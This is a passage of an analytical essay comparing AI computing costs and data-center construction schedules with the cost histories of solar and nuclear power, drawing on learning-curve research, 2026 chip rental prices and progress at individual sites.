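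The formulas did better than the experts overall. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Their middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study by the research institute CMCC. The experts tended to give narrower ranges, which suggests they were overconfident. But both methods were too pessimistic, with middle estimates above the actual cost in five of six cases.

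This seems to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's finding that long-range forecasts tend to be slightly optimistic. But Meng and colleagues looked no more than ten years ahead, and all six technologies benefited from the same wave of climate policy, so the six forecast errors are not independent.

Experts may also hesitate to forecast a dramatic change even when the trend points to one. In 2021, a researcher named Gambhir told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a technology will get 80% cheaper in ten years, although solar had already done so. In October 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* reported that many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic.

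American utilities raised their cost estimates for each new group of reactors, but not by enough to keep up with rising costs. Solar modelers expected costs to fall but underestimated how far. Both would have forecast better by giving more weight to the existing cost trend. Optimism doesn't explain this shared error, because the solar modelers were too pessimistic. Forecasters of electricity demand would have done better by giving the past trend less weight, so this is hardly a general rule, but extrapolating the trend has a good record for unit costs.

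### Small, simple and identical

One explanation for why costs fall quickly for solar panels but not for reactors is unit size. A company that makes millions of panels can try a new design in the next batch and scrap it cheaply if it fails, which a company that builds one reactor every few years can't do. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* adds that small units are less risky for buyers and need less money up front, so they can spread faster, and under Wright's law faster sales also mean faster cost reductions.

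Sweerts and colleagues tested this by comparing the learning rates of 41 energy technologies with the size of a typical unit. The learning rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in size. It was 30% for lithium-ion batteries for electronic devices, 23% for solar panels and 1% for hydroelectric plants. A large reactor has roughly 2.5 million times the capacity of a solar panel, so its expected learning rate would be about ten percentage points lower.

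But unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation among the 41 technologies. It is also related to what the technologies do, since household appliances are mostly small. Technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, averaged 20%, compared with 14% for storage and 10% for energy supply. Sweerts and colleagues say that fitting the relationship separately within each group gives reason to doubt comparisons across groups. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body, has published a similar chart, but it uses the same data, so it isn't independent support.

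Another explanation is complexity. If improving one part of a product forces engineers to redesign several others, the extra costs may cancel the saving from the improvement. In a 2011 mathematical model, McNerney and colleagues found that costs fall more slowly with experience when each change affects more parts.

Computer chips are an apparent exception, since they are among the most complicated objects anyone makes and yet became cheaper extremely fast. But the model's prediction depends on how many parts have to change together, not on the total number of parts, and much of a chip consists of a few small designs repeated a huge number of times. This defense of the model is reasonable, but it makes complexity harder to measure in advance, because someone has to judge which connections count.

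Customization may matter too. A factory can sell the same solar panel in Spain and in Japan, but a reactor or a geothermal plant has to suit its site and the local rules, so builders can reuse less of what they learned on the last one. In 2020, Malhotra and Schmidt combined complexity and customization in a scheme for classifying technologies. Sievert and colleagues later turned that scheme into a forecasting method in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts to rate how complex and how customized each component was, rather than to predict costs, which experts do badly. They then used the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings.

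When Sievert and colleagues checked this against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their projected ranges overlapped the real ones by 83 to 100%. That is better evidence than an explanation made up after the results were known. Still, the test covered only three technologies, wide ranges overlap easily, and the experts already knew which of the three had become cheap.

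Complexity and customization probably explain more about which technologies get cheaper than unit size does, and they fit the construction record, where solar farms have tiny overruns and reactors have large ones. A data center combines identical, factory-made chips with a grid connection that depends on the site. A forecaster could apply one learning rate to the whole building or a separate one to each part, and the results may differ a lot. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, the same learning rate led to very different projections depending on assumptions about what shares experience with what.

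### What energy and capital add

None of these studies compares technologies of similar size, complexity and customization that differ only in how much energy or investment they need. The best available evidence is a few imperfect cases, and most of them suggest that energy and investment needs don't separately affect whether a technology gets cheaper.

Making ammonia and aluminum takes a lot of energy and very large plants, yet both got cheaper. However, most of the chemical data, which include the ammonia figures, come from a 1972 book. It was published just before the first oil crisis, so the data cover a time when energy was cheap.

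Space launch is a stronger example, since rockets are large, complicated and full of fuel. But *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed Wright's law almost perfectly, with faster improvement since about 2010. Putting a kilogram into orbit now costs roughly $3,800. If the payload launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the same curve implies a cost of about $300 by 2040, although this extends the trend well beyond what launch companies have achieved.

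A product can get cheaper even as the factories that make it get more expensive, as computer chips have. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Over 20 years, this makes a factory 32 times as expensive. But if the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in the same period. How quickly engineers can learn depends on the chips, which are small and identical, rather than on the size of the factory.

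Energy can also matter through the price of fuel. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts technologies, which can improve steadily, with commodities such as coal. According to Way and colleagues, fossil fuels cost about the same now, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction has only made up for poorer deposits. Fuel is about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so even if everything else became free, the electricity could get only about 60% cheaper unless plants burned less coal for each kilowatt-hour.

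By the same reasoning, AI's costs have much more room to fall. Electricity is about 7% of a data center's yearly cost, so computing could get 14 times cheaper before electricity became the whole bill, even without more efficient chips. High energy use therefore slows the fall in costs mainly when energy is a large part of the bill and engineers can't do much to reduce its use.

### The technologies missing from the data

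The cost records mostly cover technologies that survived, which makes learning look more common than it is. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and output, so a technology abandoned after five years couldn't qualify. Researchers also have more reason to publish an experience curve that slopes downward. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from curves that others had published, and they warn that their sample is probably strongly biased.

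Farmer and Lafond may also have made the forecasts look more accurate by excluding 13 technologies. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, but a forecaster partway through would not have had that record. A technology that improved for several years and then stalled could have been dropped from the test, along with the over-optimistic forecasts people would have made for it. The slight optimism they found in long-range forecasts is therefore probably an underestimate.

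Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Carbon capture hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Anyone who assumes a 20% learning rate for a new technology because that rate is typical of published curves is assuming that the technology will be one of the relatively few whose costs fall.

Chips have belonged to that group for decades, so an AI forecaster only has to judge whether their costs will keep falling. It is less certain that the other parts of a data center will get cheaper. Cooling equipment may well do so, since central air conditioners had the highest learning rate, 39%, of the 41 technologies Sweerts and colleagues studied. Way and colleagues lacked detailed enough cost records for electricity networks and assumed that their costs would stay the same. The fall in transistor costs gives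 little reason to expect grid connections to get cheaper too.

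## Is computing getting cheaper while AI spends more on it?

AI developers spend far more on computing every year, even though computing is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The cost per operation has therefore fallen by about 30% a year. Cheaper computing alone would have raised training compute only 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets.

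Those budgets have grown rapidly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In November 2026, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported quarterly data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

American utilities also spent more and more on reactors, but they got less for each dollar. Rising total spending therefore doesn't show that AI has nuclear power's cost problem.

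### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI measures chip performance per dollar by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the same computing costs about a third less each year.

Three years is a short record, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives the same average of 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold in nine years.

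Nearly all of the gain in computing per dollar comes from new chip designs. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025, so a developer who wants much cheaper computing has to buy a newer chip.

Prices can also differ a lot from costs. Nvidia's gross margin is about 70%, according to the broker Bernstein's analysis in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Google's TPU v6e chip seems to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI values the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, without the profit Google would add if it sold the chip. Competition could therefore lower the price of computing even if chips stopped improving, and a shortage could raise it even while they improve.

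These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated capacity could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

Performance per watt has probably grown about as fast as performance per dollar, although the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. If that price stays the same while performance per dollar rises 49%, performance per watt must also rise about 49%.

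### What the largest training runs cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but rental prices allow a rough estimate. Training a leading model takes about 10^26 operations, and an H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Assuming it averages 40% of that speed, the run takes about 35 million chip-hours. Renters were paying $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to one index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the run would cost about $96 million.

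A run ten times larger would cost nearly $1 billion on the same chips. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million to $4.3 billion in three years.

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At that ratio, a developer that spends $100 million on a final run spends more than $400 million on research computing, including that run.

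### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of completing a task matters more to users than the price of an operation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

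*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an even faster fall in price. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17-fold a year. That rate may be unusually high because there were few competing products at the start of the period.

Customers can still end up spending more, because they move to better models and use them more. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks required more expensive models. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of a token, the small piece of text that AI companies charge for, fell by 39% in November 2026 from the month before. But use rose by 79%, so spending rose by 8%. Some of the fall in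 price may reflect customers switching to cheaper models.

### Chip rents went up in 2026

Renting a chip normally gets cheaper as better ones come out, but in 2026 it got more expensive. By spring, the price of renting an H100 chip had risen 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which attributes the rise to soaring demand for coding agents and open models. Memory chip prices had also risen.

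The increases lasted more than half a year. The spot rental price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was 28% higher in November than in May, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. In November, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

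The shortage may now be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. But in the week to November 28, rent for the B200 rose 4.7% while rent for the newer B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so it's too early to say the increases are over. The price of two-year B200 contracts had risen only 14% since May, half as much as spot rents had, which suggests that renters didn't expect the shortage to last.

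Rents are hard to measure, so these percentages are approximate. In October, the index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median posted rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while rents for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the increase for the newest group probably comes from the addition of more powerful chips.

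A 28% price increase cancels about seven months of improvement at the usual 49% a year. On trend, prices would also have fallen further during the six months in which they rose, so anyone paying the November spot rent for a B200 was about 13 months behind the trend. Companies that owned their chips or had signed long contracts avoided most of the increase.

Scarcity raised these rents, whereas reactors became more expensive because each kilowatt took more labor and materials. High rents encourage suppliers to make more chips, so rents are more likely to come back down than reactor costs were. More expensive memory is a bigger concern because it raises the cost of producing new chips. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.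 Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar stop at the end of 2025, so they don't include any of these increases.

### If power or buildings cost twice as much

Epoch AI's data-center model now estimates an investment of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, down from its 2025 estimate of $44 billion. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion.

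In Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion, AI chips account for 39%, networking 13%, ordinary processors 3% and storage a little over 1%. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers, 4% for backup power units and 4% for cooling.

In Epoch AI's yearly cost model, the owner has to recover 24% of the price of servers and networking each year, but only 13% of the price of the building, because the equipment wears out sooner. Applying these rates to the $38 billion gives a rough estimate of how much doubling each cost would add to the total yearly cost of $8.5 billion.

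| Cost that doubles | Increase in initial investment | Increase in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 68% | 73% |
| Building, land and utility works | 32% | 18% |
| Electricity | 0% | 7% |

If construction and electricity both cost twice as much, computing would cost about 25% more. At the recent rate of improvement, better chips would offset that in about seven months, because they do more work in the same building with the same power. Higher construction costs affect nuclear electricity far more, since construction makes up most of its cost.

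Electricity may cost more than Epoch AI assumes. Bernstein's estimate is more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion a year, because it assumes that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the site always runs at full power. Electricity would then be about 14% of the yearly cost, which is still a small share.

Hardware prices are a more serious uncertainty. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes $32 billion for 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each. Bernstein's figures for the previous generation imply about $20 billion.

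The two estimates may not cover exactly the same equipment, but they suggest that the price of hardware per watt has started to rise. Computing would still get cheaper if performance per watt rose by more than the roughly 60% increase in price per watt.

### Getting the same result with less compute

Developers also find methods that need less compute for the same performance. Estimates of this algorithmic progress vary widely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which criticizes the usual figures, lists three prominent estimates that imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls about 3- to 4-fold a year. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress*, which attributes about a 3-fold yearly improvement to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

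A threefold yearly gain from better algorithms seems a reasonable central estimate. Combined with a 49% yearly improvement in chips, it would reduce the cost of repeating a $100 million training run to about $22 million after one year and $5 million after two. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses similar figures for "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. It multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10-fold.

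Much higher estimates usually measure something else. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a new model on an older one's answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes models trained this way. Its estimates from two families of Meta's Llama models are 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but the uncertainty ranges run from little or no progress to 10-fold.

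This uncertainty matters a lot for whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated that process with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

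### Do better methods need bigger computers?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that better methods would arrive at the same pace whatever happened to hardware. If they did, they would keep AI improving during a slowdown in construction. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

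Researchers first removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of model, while the actual gain was 7.9-fold. Even after adding inventions they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

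They then compared models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved proportionally more as developers used more compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gave a factor of 77.

A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data also produced a gain that grew with scale. Together with the change described above, it accounts for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

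By this account, some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just two, whose benefits grew as budgets rose. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, whereas a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year. If so, a lasting slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, making it more likely that late data centers would delay AI capabilities.

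The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for leading models depend on a very long extrapolation. The reconstruction also leaves out better training data and stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* didn't have enough data to test whether progress depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that we mostly care about future improvements, and two past inventions are weak evidence about whether the next ones will depend on scale too.

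### Between a solar farm and a reactor

Most of the money in an AI data center pays for small, identical units. Bernstein's prices imply that a one-gigawatt site has about 5,900 racks of 72 chips each, or more than 400,000 chips. Units like these tend to get cheaper quickly, as solar panels did. Data centers also open in stages, so owners can start using a site before it is complete.

The building is less standardized, but it is much quicker to construct than a reactor. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

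Grid connections and chip factories are more like reactors because they are large single projects. A large site needs its own substation, and the power supply limits where companies can build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that American developers are choosing states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles. AI computing therefore resembles solar power more in cost than in schedule, since a cheap part can still delay the whole site.

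AI's main equipment also goes out of date sooner than that of solar farms or reactors. Reactors last for decades, while the chip lifetimes in Epoch AI's cost model range from three to seven years. When performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a dollar buys seven times as much performance after five years, so an owner may replace chips that still work. But the high chip rental prices of 2026 show that old chips can stay valuable for longer when computing is scarce.

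Replacement costs are easy to overlook while the industry is growing quickly. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of all the computing power ever sold. But if sales stopped growing and chips lasted five years, within five years every new chip would be replacing an old one. US nuclear capacity lasted much longer after utilities stopped ordering reactors than computing capacity would without new chips, because the finished reactors kept running.

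Buildings and grid connections outlast the chips, which makes later upgrades easier. If hardware prices per watt stayed flat, an owner could refit a one-gigawatt site after five years for about $26 billion and get seven times the computing power from the same grid connection. The refit might also need new wiring and cooling, because racks are using more power and Bernstein expects a move to 800-volt designs by 2027.

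## Are AI data centres being finished on schedule?

Cheaper chips don't help a developer who lacks a finished building or enough power to run them. Companies have announced far more data centres than they are building. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), developers said they would open nearly 600 US projects in 2026, with a total capacity of over 30 GW. By April, SynMax, which monitors construction sites by satellite, expected only about 200 projects, with about 10 GW, to open that year.

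### One count under two names

In February the energy research firm Sightline Climate (2026) reported that developers had announced 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts worldwide since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The firm expected 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity to be unfinished at the end of the year.

Sightline Climate is now called Currence, as its founders announced in June (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby! #300*). *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports the company's July figures, which cover 777 data centers, with 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW under construction and 30 to 50% likely to be late. Because Sightline's count and Currence's come from the same company, we should treat them as one estimate, and we can't tell from the July figures how much construction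 began after February.

Sightline's figures are hard to reconcile. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW is late, then 8 to 11 GW will open on time. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to go from no visible work to full operation in ten months, although Sightline says construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Either about 70% of the capacity will be late, or more than 5 GW was already under construction.

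Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) think the construction figure is far too low. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they report that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, not counting buildings other developers were putting up.

They also think that many announced projects never had a realistic 2026 date. The Data City campus was supposed to reach 5 GW, with 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. The developer of the Cloudburst campus in Texas announced 1.2 GW but planned only 50 MW for 2026. Counting the whole campus as due in 2026 overstates the plan 24-fold and makes the project look far behind schedule.

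Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that the big cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease. These small changes are reassuring only if the original forecast was accurate.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated in June that 12 of the 24 GW of data-centre capacity due in the United States in 2026 was under construction, according to The Register. Sightline put the US total due that year at 12 GW, with about a third under construction (Futurism, 2026).

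| Estimate | Area | Due in 2026 (GW) | Under construction or expected (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | World | 16 | 5 under construction, 8 to 11 expected on time |
| Sightline Climate, spring | US | 12 | About 4 under construction |
| SynMax, April | US | Over 30 | About 10 expected |
| Jefferies, June | US | 24 | 12 under construction |

The firms disagree most about how much capacity was due, because they count different announcements. SynMax expects two-thirds of the capacity on its list to miss 2026. Sightline's list is much shorter, so cutting it by two-thirds would probably remove many data centers that are under way.

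Estimates differ even for the data-centre capacity completed in 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's figure of nearly 6 GW worldwide, a record. BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery* gives Jefferies' figure as 8.9 GW, while SynMax puts US additions alone at about 11 GW. Sightline leaves out small sites, which may explain some of the gap. By Sightline's figures, yearly construction would grow by at least a third in 2026 and could nearly double, whereas by SynMax's, US construction would fall slightly. This disagreement matters more for an AI timeline than the share of projects that are late.

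Nobody can score these forecasts until 2026 ends. In late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers with enough power for 15.7 GW of computing equipment, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. But those figures cover everything now standing at the sites, including capacity from earlier years.

SynMax, Currence and SemiAnalysis all sell this kind of data, so each gains if customers distrust developers' announcements and rival trackers. Epoch AI publishes its site records for free, although it sells custom research.

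### Never begun, or begun and late

Sightline reported that 26% of the data-centre capacity expected in 2025 was late and that developers had pushed back the opening dates of another 10% of projects. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) also gives the 26% figure, but as a share of 110 projects. Either way, roughly two-thirds or three-quarters opened on time, compared with 7% of the green hydrogen capacity announced for 2023.

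The share of AI data centres finished on schedule is hard to know because many companies don't publish completion dates. Amazon, Meta and Stargate, a $500 billion program to build data centres for OpenAI, withheld theirs from Sightline's researchers. Companies that disclose more also look worse than secretive ones with the same delays. The developer QTS, for example, publishes the status of its projects, which shows that about a quarter of its nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction after its promised completion date, the end of 2025.

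Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations by February. However, its analyst Olivia Wang said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Most of the projects were also less than two years old, so developers may not have given up on the bad ones yet. By June, Zou and Taylor estimated that roughly half of announced US capacity would never be built.

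Abandoned projects don't necessarily mean that less computing capacity will be built than a sensible forecaster expected. Developers often announce several sites at once and see which gets permits and power first, so they may have always planned to drop the rest. Another company may also step in. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, but Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the industry as a whole didn't lose that capacity.

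*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites a regulatory-data firm that had found at least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or refused approval by October. This combined figure is less useful than separate counts would be, because a project that opens three months late counts the same as one that never opens.

The figures for later years also look worse than they are. Futurism reports that developers had announced 21.5 GW of US capacity for 2027, but only 6.3 GW of it was under construction. If construction takes 12 to 18 months, a site due at the end of 2027 didn't need to have started by the spring of 2026.

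### What counts as late, and as finished

Sightline's forecast for 2026 uses the end of the year as the deadline, so a data center due in January can open eleven months late and still count as on time, while a one-month slip from December into January counts as a delay. The Financial Times used SynMax's data to look for projects likely to miss their own deadlines by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that 40% of construction may be delayed.

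For one of those projects, a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the apparent delay depends heavily on which deadline is used. Tom's Hardware says the entire ten-building campus is due in the second half of 2026. In early April, builders had cleared six plots and shown signs of progress on one. SynMax thought a single building might be ready by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic. This looks like a delay of years, but OpenAI and Oracle insisted that they were on schedule.

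Epoch AI's account narrows the disagreement, because Epoch applies the late-2026 date only to the first building and expects the whole campus to be finished at the end of 2028. The 2026 date is also for handing the building over to the tenant, who still has to get the computers running. If the first building slips into 2027, it will probably be only months late.

The size of the campus depends on which power is counted. The developer reports 1.4 GW of IT power, meaning power for the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates about 2 GW of total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting.

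Trackers have to infer when a site becomes operational because satellite images don't show whether the servers inside are running. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a half-built campus from a finished one, but an estimated opening date could easily be off by a couple of months.

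### Once construction starts

Projects that break ground are being built faster than before. SynMax reviewed 138 US data centres scheduled for 2025, totalling 9 GW, and found that the median time from first structure to opening was five months shorter than in its earlier data. That is a big improvement if construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

SynMax also found that large campuses took no longer than small ones, and recommends that planners stop adding time for size. It credits standard modular designs and better control of supplies. This fits with solar farms, where repeated parts seem to keep projects on schedule. But very large campuses made up 94% of the sample. If that is a share of projects, SynMax had only about eight others to compare them with, too few to rule out that larger campuses take moderately longer.

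Its median also leaves out the most extreme delays and a few unusually fast projects. One of those fast projects was a Meta site where workers began clearing land in April 2025 and put chips in weatherproof tents before the permanent buildings were ready. But Meta's 11 projects were slower than average as a group.

SynMax starts timing when a structure appears, so the faster construction it reports doesn't show that the whole process is faster. A company that finishes the building five months sooner may lose that time waiting for a permit. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that it can take more than four years from buying land to delivering a data center.

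### Abilene, building by building

Stargate's main campus at Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe, the company building it, began work in June 2024. In March 2025 it expected to energize the first two buildings by the end of June 2025 and finish the other six in mid-2026 (Crusoe 2025).

On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the first building in full operation that month and the second in late December. The first phase was therefore three to six months late if "energized" meant working computers. It may have been on time if "energized" meant only that the power was on, because Oracle had begun delivering servers in June.

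Two buildings in about a year is still the fastest construction that Cleanview, another data-center tracker, has measured, according to its piece *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. But the same piece cites a report by The Information that power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

The third and fourth buildings fell behind schedule. Their permits gave March 2026 as the completion date, a year after Crusoe began work on them. Epoch AI counted them as operational in its April report, but Oracle then said that only 200 megawatts was running, enough for two buildings. Epoch AI moved its estimate for the other two to late May, and Cleanview thought they still weren't online in June.

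Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, giving the campus 824 megawatts, but Oracle hadn't confirmed this. Epoch AI assumed that the eighth building would take as long to fit out as the third had.

If that estimate is right, the campus as a whole was about four months late. Measured against the second phase's mid-2026 deadline, the buildings in that phase were less than two months late on average, because the third and fourth opened before it, though after their own deadlines. OpenAI could use the buildings that opened first while it waited for the rest.

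### Colossus 2 and the race to one gigawatt

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 28, 2025, and SpaceXAI projected that the site would reach 1 GW in 12 months. By October 2025 the site had about 239 MW of IT power.

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was operational and the first gigawatt training cluster in the world, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*. But Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power that month, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June. Including cooling, the site had passed 1 gigawatt by June, about five months after Musk's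 announcement.

Colossus 2 is three or four months behind its 12-month plan, but it is hardly a failure. By late November it had 1,246 megawatts of IT power, more than any other data center Epoch AI tracks.

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast from construction progress and permits that five sites, including Colossus 2, would each pass 1 GW of total facility power by July 2026. We can roughly check those forecasts by multiplying later estimates of the sites' IT power by 1.2 to 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for overheads at peak load.

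| Site | Expected to reach 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached it around March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached it by mid-June |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 to 0.9 GW in late November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 to 0.95 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Reached it around November |

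All five sites appear to have missed their forecast month, though none of the forecasts looked more than eight months ahead and construction was well under way at every site. The estimates are rough enough that Prometheus or Fayetteville might have passed 1 GW, and the five forecasts aren't independent tests, because one team made them all with one method. Still, the misses are a sign of a small bias toward early dates, even among people who can see the construction site and have nothing to gain from optimism.

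New Carlisle in Indiana was the first of the five to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* records land clearing in February 2024, 398 megawatts of IT power in June 2025 and 910 in March 2026. The site took about 25 months to reach 1 GW, compared with roughly 29 for Abilene. Colossus 2 was the quickest to build, at roughly 15 months, but it started a year after New Carlisle.

### Data centers and reactors

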